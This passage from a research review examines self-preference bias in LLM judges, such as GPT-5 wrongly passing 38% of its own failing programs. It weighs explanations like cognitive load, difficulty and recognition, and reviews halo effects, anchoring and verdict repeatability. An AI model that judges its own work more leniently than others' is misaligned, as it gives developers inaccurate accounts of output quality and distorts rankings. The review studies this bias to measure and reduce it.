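| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

The figure of 20.15 comes from GPT-5's judgements of code. Its programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. It made the same error on an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-oss-120B had the next highest ratio on code, at 5.97, while Gemma 3 12B (0.97) and Qwen 3 235B showed no self-preference.

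The intervals for code are probably too narrow. They come from resampling individual tests, but each problem has about 33 tests, and one bug can make a program fail many of them. If every failing program had failed all its tests, GPT-5's 337 failures would come from only about ten programs.

The ratio can also hide self-preference in a lenient judge. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so even if it had passed every one of its own, its ratio would have been only 1.04. Its actual ratio of 1.03 is therefore not very informative. On code, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 78% of its own failures and 58% of other models', a gap of 20 percentage points but a ratio of only 1.34.

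Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but the evidence for most of them is weak. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its answers failed only 32 criteria. It wrongly passed seven of these, compared with about five if it had applied the same rate as it did to other models. When the researchers compared whole answers instead of single criteria, the interval was clearly above 1 for three judges: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. At least 88% of each judge's mistakes in its own favour were ties that should have been losses, so the judges mostly overlooked a failure and seldom declared their own worse answer the winner.

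On HealthBench, six judges had ratios clearly above 1 and four had ratios clearly below it. On final scores out of 100, adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more than the reference did (4.1 to 5.2), and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more (10.3 to 11.6). Gemma 3 4B also gave the 12B and 27B versions 8.5 and 5.8 extra points, so it may have been rewarding something the family has in common. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves slightly less than the reference did, although Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves.

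If a judge helped set the HealthBench reference, the reference can also hide that judge's bias. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five models that voted on the reference, and its ratio was 1.00. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without its votes, its ratio rose to 1.30.

### How much difficulty explains

A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak model's. Roytburg and colleagues raised a similar concern about earlier studies, and it matters here too. Pombal and colleagues used the average accuracy of all 12 judges on a program's tests to measure how hard that program was to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs where average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

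They then recalculated GPT-5's ratio in two ways. One compared its failures only with failures in equally difficult programs. The other used tests that both GPT-5 and one other fairly strong model had failed.

| Failures compared | GPT-5's ratio on code | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.15 | 16.57–24.58 |
| Programs judged with 50–60% accuracy | 13.74 | 9.94–19.29 |
| Programs judged with 60–70% accuracy | 14.66 | 8.94–21.48 |
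| Programs judged with 70–80% accuracy | 7.36 | 1.50–15.55 |
| Programs judged with 80–90% accuracy | 0.00 | – |
| Tests that Qwen 3 235B also failed | 12.33 | 6.45–39.00 |
| Tests that GPT-oss-120B also failed | 7.14 | 3.92–23.52 |
| Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed | 5.45 | 3.07–12.80 |

Difficulty explains much of the original figure, but GPT-5 still passes its own failures several times as often in most of these comparisons. In the easiest group, however, it caught all of its roughly 72 failures, so whether it passes its own faulty code seems to depend on what is wrong with it.

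The controls matter for other judges too. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed clearly above 1 in three of the same four difficulty groups, but GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 and 1.98 in the two hardest groups, neither clearly above 1. On HealthBench, the researchers compared each judge's answers only with those of models in the same third of the quality ranking. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Small departures from 1 on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on the choice of comparison models.

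None of these controls rules out a judge repeating its own mistake. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread it again when it checks the code. It could then miss its own bug but catch a different bug in another model's program, even if both programs fail the same test. A useful further experiment would be to give GPT-5 another model's program with the same bug.

GPT-oss-120B's verdicts also suggest that authorship doesn't fully explain the bias. It wrongly passed its own failures 5.97 times as often as those of unrelated models, but GPT-5's failures 8.95 times as often. The corresponding figure for GPT-5 judging GPT-oss-120B's code is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. The family ratio of 11.91 implies that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.7 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's, but the direct comparison gives 5.49.

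### Recognition, familiarity and length

The link between recognition and self-preference is clearest on code. Among the nine openly available models, the interval for the ratio was 1.75 to 2.02 for code the judge identified as its own and 0.67 to 0.78 for the rest. On IFEval, the ratios were 1.16 for recognised answers and 1.09 for the others, and their intervals overlap. On HealthBench, judges were close to neutral towards answers they recognised (1.01) and harsher on the others (0.78).

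Familiarity explained less. The interval for the ratio stayed above 1 (1.10 to 2.61) even for the most familiar quarter of programs. The researchers could say little about unfamiliar text because a judge's own output is rarely unfamiliar to it. They also couldn't run either test on GPT-5 or the Claude models, so the largest ratio in the study remains unexplained.

On code, the ratio across all 12 judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which again makes difficulty part of the explanation.

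### Four ways to use the same criteria

To see whether the format matters, Pombal and colleagues gave the nine open models the same IFEval criteria in four ways:

- **One criterion per call:** The judge sees one answer and one criterion, and marks it as met or not met.
- **All criteria in one call:** The judge sees one answer and the whole list, and marks each criterion.
- **Direct assessment:** The judge sees the same list but reports only how many criteria the answer meets, such as 2/3.
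- **Pairwise comparison:** The judge sees the list and two answers, and says which answer meets the criteria better or calls a tie. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the winners differed.

Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other formats. Judging each criterion separately produced about as much self-preference as direct assessment, so giving separate verdicts had no clear advantage over giving a single count. Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers side by side may help a judge identify and favour its own.

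Part of the difference could come from the ratio itself. A judge that passes every criterion gives both answers full marks, and the resulting tie counts as a mistake in favour of the worse answer. Eight of the nine open models wrongly passed between 62% and 96% of unrelated models' failures on single criteria. If a judge wrongly lets 80% of other models' worse answers tie or win, its ratio can't exceed 1.25, but at 40% it could reach 2.5. Pairwise comparison might therefore show a higher ratio partly because the judges made fewer mistakes overall. The tables of error rates cover only criterion-by-criterion verdicts, so this explanation can't be checked against them.

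Giving the judge one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than giving it the whole list. The researchers speculate that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. This is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller questions made judges fairer.

These results seem to conflict with the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, which replaces separate numerical scores with pairwise choices on five dimensions. If pairwise comparison encourages self-preference, that part of the remedy should increase it. But the two studies test different things. Pombal and colleagues gave every judge in their comparison the full list of criteria, even for a single overall verdict, and varied how the judge reported its verdict. Yang and colleagues' original prompt gave no criteria, so their study varies what the judge is told to consider.

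The studies also measure different things. Yang and colleagues look at choices between answers of roughly equal quality, where ties are not allowed and neither choice is a mistake, while Pombal and colleagues count mistakes about answers that should lose. The baseline in Yang and colleagues' experiment was almost certainly pairwise already, so their 31.5% reduction does not show that pairwise choices are fairer than separate scores.

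Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its results show that self-preference can depend heavily on the task. It strongly favoured other models' answers to everyday requests, but it wrongly passed its own failing code 1.78 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

### More reasoning

Pombal and colleagues also varied how much reasoning GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before giving each verdict on IFEval. With GPT-5, the ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high. All three intervals were wide and included 1, so the differences are little evidence that effort changed the ratio.

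Claude's results changed more. At its default setting, it gave the correct verdict on 84% of criteria and had a ratio of 0.98. At low effort, its accuracy rose to 92% and its ratio to 1.56 (1.15 to 2.08). At high effort, its accuracy was almost the same and its ratio was 1.63.

The ratio can rise even when the judge makes fewer mistakes in its own favour. At its default setting, Claude wrongly passed about 36% of its own failures and 37% of other models'. If reasoning cut these rates to 24% and 15%, the ratio would rise to 1.6. But the remaining mistakes would help Claude's own answers more than other models', which matters for a ranking.

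### Which criteria are most affected

Some HealthBench criteria describe a fault, such as failing to give accurate information, and an answer loses points if it meets them. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference on these negative criteria. In a regression that estimates how much each feature of a criterion adds to self-preference, a negative criterion multiplied the odds of a mistake in the judge's own favour by 1.08.

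The conversation's topic mattered more. Compared with conversations that had no topic label, the multiplier was 2.15 for emergency referrals, 2.14 for global health and 6.53 for communication. The interval for communication runs from about 1.1 to 38, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

HealthBench also labels each criterion with an aspect of quality, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality. These aspects resemble the dimensions in other rubrics, and none had a clear effect on self-preference. A majority vote across dimensions limits bias best when the bias affects only one or two of them, but the researchers found no sign that self-preference was concentrated in this way. The evidence is limited because the regression pools judges that favour themselves with judges that do the opposite, so their effects can cancel out.

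### Panels of judges

A developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of the five judges in the first table. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18 (3.64 to 4.69), and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no change was clear.

The remaining 4.18 can't come from GPT-5 alone. It has only one vote and a wrong pass needs three, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake each time. This suggests that GPT-5's failures are hard for judges in general to catch, but a panel that misses them would still give GPT-5 an unfair advantage in a ranking. The ratio for Llama 4 Maverick's programs fell to 0.48, so the panel missed their failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models.

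A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. But on tests that every model's program had failed, where any verdict of "passed" is wrong, the five judges agreed more than chance would produce, so they shared some mistakes. Removing the criteria on which judges disagreed most also reduced self-preference on IFEval, although this could remove difficult but important criteria.

### Other tests with rubrics

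*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a more direct test of whether naming dimensions helps. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then saw all eight answers to a question without their authors' names, scored them for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (1.18 to 1.26). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, 2.94 places.

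For 100 of the questions, the same judges ranked the answers without any dimensions or scores. The average was 1.26 places (1.16 to 1.36), so the rubric made almost no difference. A reduction of 31.5%, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, would have lowered the average to about 0.86. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference.

That conclusion is too broad for a test of one rubric with five general dimensions. The judges also didn't have to base their rankings on their scores, so the experiment tested separate ratings without a fixed rule for combining them. Such a rule could matter, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them 2.22 places higher. But raw scores partly reflect how strict a judge is in general. In a second task with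 simulated consultations, judges still favoured their own models after the researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

Some smaller checks found little or no self-preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Claude Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Luna therefore showed no preference for its own answers, and Claude's preference of 0.003 is negligible. The comparison covered only one model from each family, so the result may not apply to others. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for individual judges to report fewer failures by models from their own family.

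*K-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on real scientific requests. Two of its three judges were also being tested, and after adjustment for strictness and quality, only one of them was markedly more lenient with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. The researchers could not tell whether Sol recognised a related model or assessed its quality differently.

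## Whether lower load explains the effect in language models

Yang and colleagues concede that their comparison with human working memory is only a functional analogy, and the fall in self-preference scores alone can't confirm the load explanation. That would take evidence that something in a language model behaves like a limited working memory, and that a judge favours its own answers more when it is near this limit.

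### What could count as load

Three features of a judging task could plausibly act as load: the number of instructions the judge must follow at once, the amount of text in its context (the prompt plus what the model has written so far), and the reasoning it must do without writing it down. A language model puts each token through a fixed number of processing steps, so a judge that must answer immediately with one letter can't gain more steps by writing out its reasoning first.

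*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) compares working memory to a model's "attention budget". Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when producing the next one. The paper interprets performance ceilings as overload, which occurs when the context demands more than this budget. This interpretation risks the same circularity as the human research.

Other parts of the analogy don't apply to language models. A teacher reading a second essay may have forgotten details of the first, but a model keeps the exact text of both answers in its context. It also doesn't get tired or take shortcuts to spare itself effort.

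### Limits that researchers have measured

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept each problem the same and changed only how the prompt presented it. Five small open models solved mathematics problems, followed chains of linked facts and completed analogies that depended on a hidden rule. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

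| Change to the prompt | Mathematics | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also remember three words | +0.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Also count a keyword | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Also do some arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Shuffle the steps within each problem | −13.2 | −2.5 | −20.7 |
| Shuffle the steps across problems | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Leave one detail to be inferred | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

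The three extra tasks most resemble a judge having to answer several questions, and they hurt performance much less than shuffling did. Irrelevant text can hurt it more than the extra tasks did. Gupta and colleagues also had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen 3 models answer questions about legal contracts. When the prompt contained 50 passages instead of one, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 74.4 to 47.5 out of 100.

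These effects may not come from a single, limited working memory filling up. Gupta and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise high-load prompts from a model's internal activity. Given a high-load prompt and a low-load one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it ranked them correctly about 93% of the time for kinds of load it had seen in training but only 65% for a kind it had not. If all kinds of load filled the same working memory, the internal activity should have been more similar across them.

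Other researchers have tried to measure how many instructions a model can handle. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, or 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. In an earlier benchmark, IFScale, models had to write business reports containing between 10 and 500 given keywords. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored these reports and found that 24 model configurations followed between 6.7% and 68.9% of the instructions at 500 keywords.

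In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed them all. Small error rates on individual rules could produce this result without a collapse in performance. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in only about 1.7% of its answers (0.95⁸⁰).

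Some combinations of instructions cause trouble much sooner. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 obeyed a rule on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when writing Python code. With five other style rules added, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. Particular rules may have interfered with each other to cause such a large drop, since GPT-4o mini could handle dozens of simple rules.

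The comparison with human memory goes back further. Kutomanov recounts that George Miller estimated the span of short-term memory at about seven items and that Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a standard memory test, the n-back task, in which the subject says whether each item matches the one *n* places earlier, and found a limit similar to the human one. Wang and Sun had models read a stream of updates and report the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two items and below 5% with 46. Across models, performance depended on size but not on how much text a model could take in.

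Models therefore have limits resembling cognitive load, but Yang and colleagues' judges were probably not close to most of them. Five dimensions are slightly more than Cowan's four items but far fewer than the rules GPT-4o mini could follow. Two answers to an everyday request are also short, and Eliav's models recalled facts almost perfectly from contexts of up to about 64,000 tokens. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports noticeable drops in performance only when a prompt contains more than 200 items to process. Reasoning without writing out the steps is a more plausible bottleneck, because comparing two answers for accuracy takes more work than replacing a word.

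A judge that makes more mistakes also doesn't necessarily favour its own answers more. Kutomanov's review describes a test by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, but by a program's count, only 21.3% did. This judge was far too lenient, but general leniency is not self-preference. Overload could even lower the self-preference score by making the judge's verdicts change more often when the order of the answers is swapped.

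### What the load explanation predicts

If load causes self-preference, the bias should grow with the number of attributes the judge weighs at once. It should shrink when each call covers a single criterion, and when the judge can reason at length before it answers.

No result settles the prediction about the number of attributes, because Yang and colleagues used the same five throughout. In Pombal and colleagues' study, self-preference on code was strongest for the longest programs, which fits the load explanation, although longer programs may also be harder to check. The test with physicians' questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* fits it less well. Each judge gave 40 scores, rating eight answers on five dimensions, and favoured its own answer about as much as when it gave no scores. The load explanation could still hold if writing down the scores reduced load as much as the extra scoring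 increased it.

That reply does not work for the structured prompt that Yang and colleagues printed, which adds five questions but still allows only one letter of output, so load should, if anything, go up. If the researchers did run this prompt, the fall in self-preference is mild evidence against their explanation. The load explanation could still be right if the judge was already weighing at least as many attributes under the plain prompt and the list helped it organise them, but the experiment does not show how many it was weighing.

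The evidence on whether separate calls reduce bias is weak. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when the judge scored one criterion per call than when it scored the whole list at once, the opposite of what the cognitive-load argument predicts. But the 541 prompts in that comparison had only 834 criteria in total, about 1.5 each, and when a prompt has one criterion, the judge's task is the same either way. The same comparison on HealthBench, which has about ten criteria per conversation, would be a much better test.

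*Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that handle images as well as text. GPT-4o performed worse on every measure when it gave its verdicts on all the criteria in one pass. The researchers' explanation is that once the model has written that an answer is better on one criterion, it becomes more likely to choose the same answer on the next. Separate calls would prevent this even for a judge with unlimited memory. The test measured how well the judge followed the criteria, not self-preference.

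The results on reasoning are mixed. Chain of thought lowered three of the four scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but more reasoning effort did not lower self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Yang and colleagues' data, the version of Qwen 3 235B that reasons before it answers had a self-preference score of 0.124, compared with 0.090 for the version that does not. By an estimate from PIR and Null-PIR, the reasoning version chose its own answer in 68% of its consistent verdicts and the other version in 61%. This is the opposite of what the load explanation would lead us to expect, but the gap of 0.034 in the scores is only about one standard error. The two versions also differed in their training and in the answers of their own that they judged, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone.

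Two other reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did little better than guessing even on clear-cut pairs, so their scores provide little evidence here.

If larger models have more capacity, the cognitive-load argument also predicts that they should favour themselves less, because the same comparison should load them less. But when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for difficulty, larger Qwen2.5 models favoured themselves more on general-knowledge questions. Larger models may also be better at recognising their own text, which could outweigh any benefit from lighter load. Even so, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that a lack of capacity causes the bias.

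### Other explanations for a reduction

**The questions may draw the judge's attention from style to content.** A judge asked which answer is more accurate has less reason to consider tone. This would fit the evidence that self-preference falls when both answers have the same style. But the five questions only partly separate style from content. The clarity question also asks which answer is better organised, and a judge may well find its own way of organising an answer the clearest. If this explanation is right, the judge should favour itself least on accuracy and most on clarity. Yang and colleagues don't report verdicts for individual dimensions, so their results can't test this.

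**The appeal to objectivity alone may explain the effect.** A model trained to follow instructions may respond to the structured prompt's stronger call for objectivity, regardless of the questions that follow. Yang and colleagues did not test the wording separately.

**Explicit criteria may replace the judge's own taste.** A judge's own answers probably fit its idea of quality, so giving it someone else's criteria could reduce its preference for them. Some of the judges Pombal and colleagues tested still favoured their own answers with explicit criteria in the prompt, but all four formats included criteria, so self-preference might have been worse without them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made a judge's scores depend less on the wording of the prompt, but did little to help it tell good answers from bad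 ones. Explicit criteria could have the same effect.

These explanations imply different fixes. A developer should pay for separate calls if load is the problem, but if the problem is the judge's preferences, one well-chosen sentence in the prompt might work as well and cost almost nothing.

### An experiment that varies the load

The simplest test of the load explanation is to add load without changing how the judge should assess quality. Researchers could keep the original one-letter prompt and also have the judge count how often a keyword appears, as Gupta and colleagues did with their problems. If load causes self-preference, the bias should rise, which none of the other explanations predicts.

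Other versions of the prompt would each test a rival explanation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) added a single sentence to a holistic prompt, for example telling the judge to focus on whether mathematical reasoning is valid. The same method could add a criterion about content or style. The style criterion should describe a style unlike the judge's own, such as short sentences without lists for a judge that favors long, formatted answers. This criterion should also reduce self-preference if any explicit standard displaces the judge's own preferences, but not if the benefit comes from attending to content.

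The table shows what each explanation predicts for self-preference when researchers make one change at a time.

| Change | Load | Attention to content | Appeal to objectivity | Explicit criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a counting task | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| Add an appeal to be objective | Same | Same | Falls | Same |
| Add a sentence about accuracy | Same or rises | Falls | Same | Falls |
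| Add a sentence about an unfamiliar style | Same or rises | Same or rises | Same | Falls |
| Move five questions from one call to five | Falls | Same | Same | Same |

For the last row, the judge should write down all five verdicts in both arrangements, and the same program should count the votes. A fall could still have another cause, because separate calls also stop one verdict from influencing the next. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping one question per call and adding the counting task to each. If lower load explains the benefit of separate calls, the extra task should reduce that benefit.

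Experiments also need to control for prompt length. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing prompts of equal length, so that researchers don't mistake an effect of length for an effect of load. They could pad the shorter prompts with neutral text to match the longest.

Yang and colleagues' 100 requests would probably be too few to detect a change of 0.05 reliably. Their typical standard error of 0.022 for one score implies about 0.031 for the difference between two independent scores. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require reducing the standard error of the difference to about 0.018, which would take roughly 300 requests. Using the same pairs in every version should reduce that number.

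The researchers should also check that the counting task lowers the judge's accuracy on pairs where one answer is moderately better. If accuracy doesn't fall, the task may not have increased the judge's load, and an unchanged self-preference score would not be evidence against the load explanation.

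## Whether the scores stay separate and repeatable

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria helps only if each score measures its own criterion. If the clarity score just reflects the judge's overall opinion, and the other scores do too, five scores add little information to one. Chen, Han and colleagues define a rubric partly by the independence of its criteria, but a judge can still give much the same answer to five distinct questions.

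Researchers have three ways to check whether a judge scores each dimension separately. They can have the judge score many answers and calculate the correlation between each pair of dimensions. They can also use factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying quantities could produce those correlations. Good answers are often both clear and accurate, so with either method, highly correlated scores may still be correct. Research on the halo effect in people had the same problem. The third method largely avoids it. Researchers deliberately damage one quality, for instance by adding spelling mistakes, and see whether the scores for other qualities also fall.

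### How little five scores can add

Suppose a judge scores answers on five dimensions, and the scores on each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows how much the five have in common when the correlation between every pair is 0.30 and when it is 0.93.

| Correlation | Share of all variation due to one factor | Typical error when predicting one score from another | How often two dimensions favour the same answer of a pair |
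|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44% | 0.95 points | 60% |
| 0.93 | 94% | 0.37 points | 88% |

The 94% is (1 + 4 × 0.93)/5. At a correlation of 0.93, the accuracy score predicts the clarity score to within about a third of a point, and a majority vote over the five dimensions mostly counts the same opinion five times.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of this size on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model. In a single response, each judge rated the pair for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the judges was above 0.93.

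The researchers also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five ratings. They fitted formulas that predict the verdict from the ratings, and recorded how much of the variation in verdicts the best formula did not account for.

| Judge | Variation in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
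| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These two findings are hard to reconcile. If a judge's five ratings nearly always agree, its overall verdict ought to agree with them too, whatever weight it gives to each. The findings may differ because the correlations compare models' average scores, while the table compares single verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of requests removes most of the noise, so a better model would score higher on every criterion even if the ratings of any one answer differed widely. When Feuer and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation, which shows how much disagreement aggregation can hide. If so, the 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence of a halo effect than it looks.

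Some of the unexplained variation may come from the procedure. The judges' prompt included an instruction to consider which criteria mattered most for each kind of request, but the formulas used the same weights for every request. And when the software could not find a verdict in a response, it recorded a tie. Still, a developer can't assume that an overall verdict written after five ratings follows from them, which is a good reason to have a program combine the ratings.

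### Earlier scores that influence later ones

A judge that writes several scores in one response may anchor on the first and keep the later ones close to it. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested this with judges now several generations old. GPT-4 scored summaries of news articles for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

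The contrast is striking but probably exaggerated, because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Without the corresponding figure for GPT-4 scoring each quality in a separate call, it is also unclear how much of the 0.979 comes from anchoring and how much from a general impression of the summary.

A second test better isolates the effect of order. The researchers moved coherence to different places in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts', using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. This is consistent with anchoring, though the effect is modest.

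Stureborg and colleagues recommend scoring one quality per call, but did not test that change by itself. Separate calls prevent anchoring on earlier scores, but it is less clear whether they reduce a general halo effect. Feuer and colleagues found that rating each criterion separately changed the scores substantially but did not change the models' ranking. They conclude that rating all the criteria at once did not cause the failures they found. But the ranking could stay the same even if the criteria became much less correlated, so the unchanged ranking is not enough to establish this.

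### Edits that damage one quality

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that judges confuse different qualities. The researchers had GPT-4 make 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 well-written texts, with each version meant to damage a particular quality. One text summarised a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet, and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper. In one altered version, Brian calls Apple the best brand and warns against Samsung, which makes the summary factually wrong but leaves the English as good as before.

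GPT-3.5 then scored the original and altered texts for 11 qualities, apparently with a separate prompt for each quality. The table shows how many points the average score, on a five-point scale, fell for four of these qualities.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Freedom from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Swap sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
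| Delete a sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Add invented details | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Contradicting the source lowered a text's fluency and coherence scores by almost three points each. Swapping sentences, which should damage coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. The judge's coherence score therefore responded far more to factual errors than to sentence order. People were much better at telling which qualities an edit affected. Hu and colleagues had 40 annotators check a sample, and with detailed definitions their answers matched the design in 94.4% of cases.

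If GPT-3.5 did score one quality per prompt, anchoring can't explain this, and separate calls won't fix it. Explicitly telling the judge to consider only the quality in question brought slight, unstable improvements. Having it check whether its evaluation had kept to the criterion had no reliable effect. GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often than GPT-3.5, but that damage also affected its scores for other qualities more.

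This matters for self-preference when a judge mistakenly finds a factual error in a rival's correct answer. A split judgement is supposed to confine the penalty to accuracy, but a judge that behaved like GPT-3.5 would also mark the rival down for logic and clarity. The rival could then lose all five votes because of one mistake.

Newer evidence on this problem is less direct. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three judges from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric in a single call. Their main conclusions were the same both ways, but those conclusions are about whether cheaper models can replace LLM judges, not how much one criterion's verdict influences another's.

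*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar merging of categories in a different task, in which 37 models answered questionnaires as human respondents. The models' answers varied along a single dimension across groups of questions that measure distinct things in people.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the method of targeted edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Earlier research mostly checked the first condition, which a judge could meet by never changing its verdict. They also found that models shown only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. High agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge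 has assessed the quality named in its prompt.

### Whether a judge repeats its verdict

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open judges three times each on identical prompts and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each judge agreed with itself. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

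When the judges gave yes/no verdicts on whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, so a yes/no format doesn't guarantee a repeatable verdict. Alphas were lower, from 0.27 to 0.56, when the judges had to choose between two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench or call a tie. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

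Repeatability also varied between dimensions. The judges scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in separate calls, and fluency was the least repeatable. But a low alpha can mislead when nearly every answer gets the same score. If two sets of ratings each use one label 95% of the time, they will agree in 90.5% of cases by chance, so a few changes bring alpha close to zero. A developer who averages several dimensions should know which are mostly noise, because a simple mean weights them all equally.

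Taking a majority vote over three runs of the judge raised agreement between its yes/no verdicts and human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling makes the verdicts repeatable, but Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that it also makes them less accurate. Their evidence is thin, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than about one standard deviation across ordinary runs. The stronger objection is that a judge without sampling always gives its most likely verdict, even when the alternative was almost as likely.

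*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flip on repetition at a temperature of 1.0, a common sampling setting. The instability was concentrated in 28% of the questions, which needed 15 or more repetitions for a 90% reliable result.

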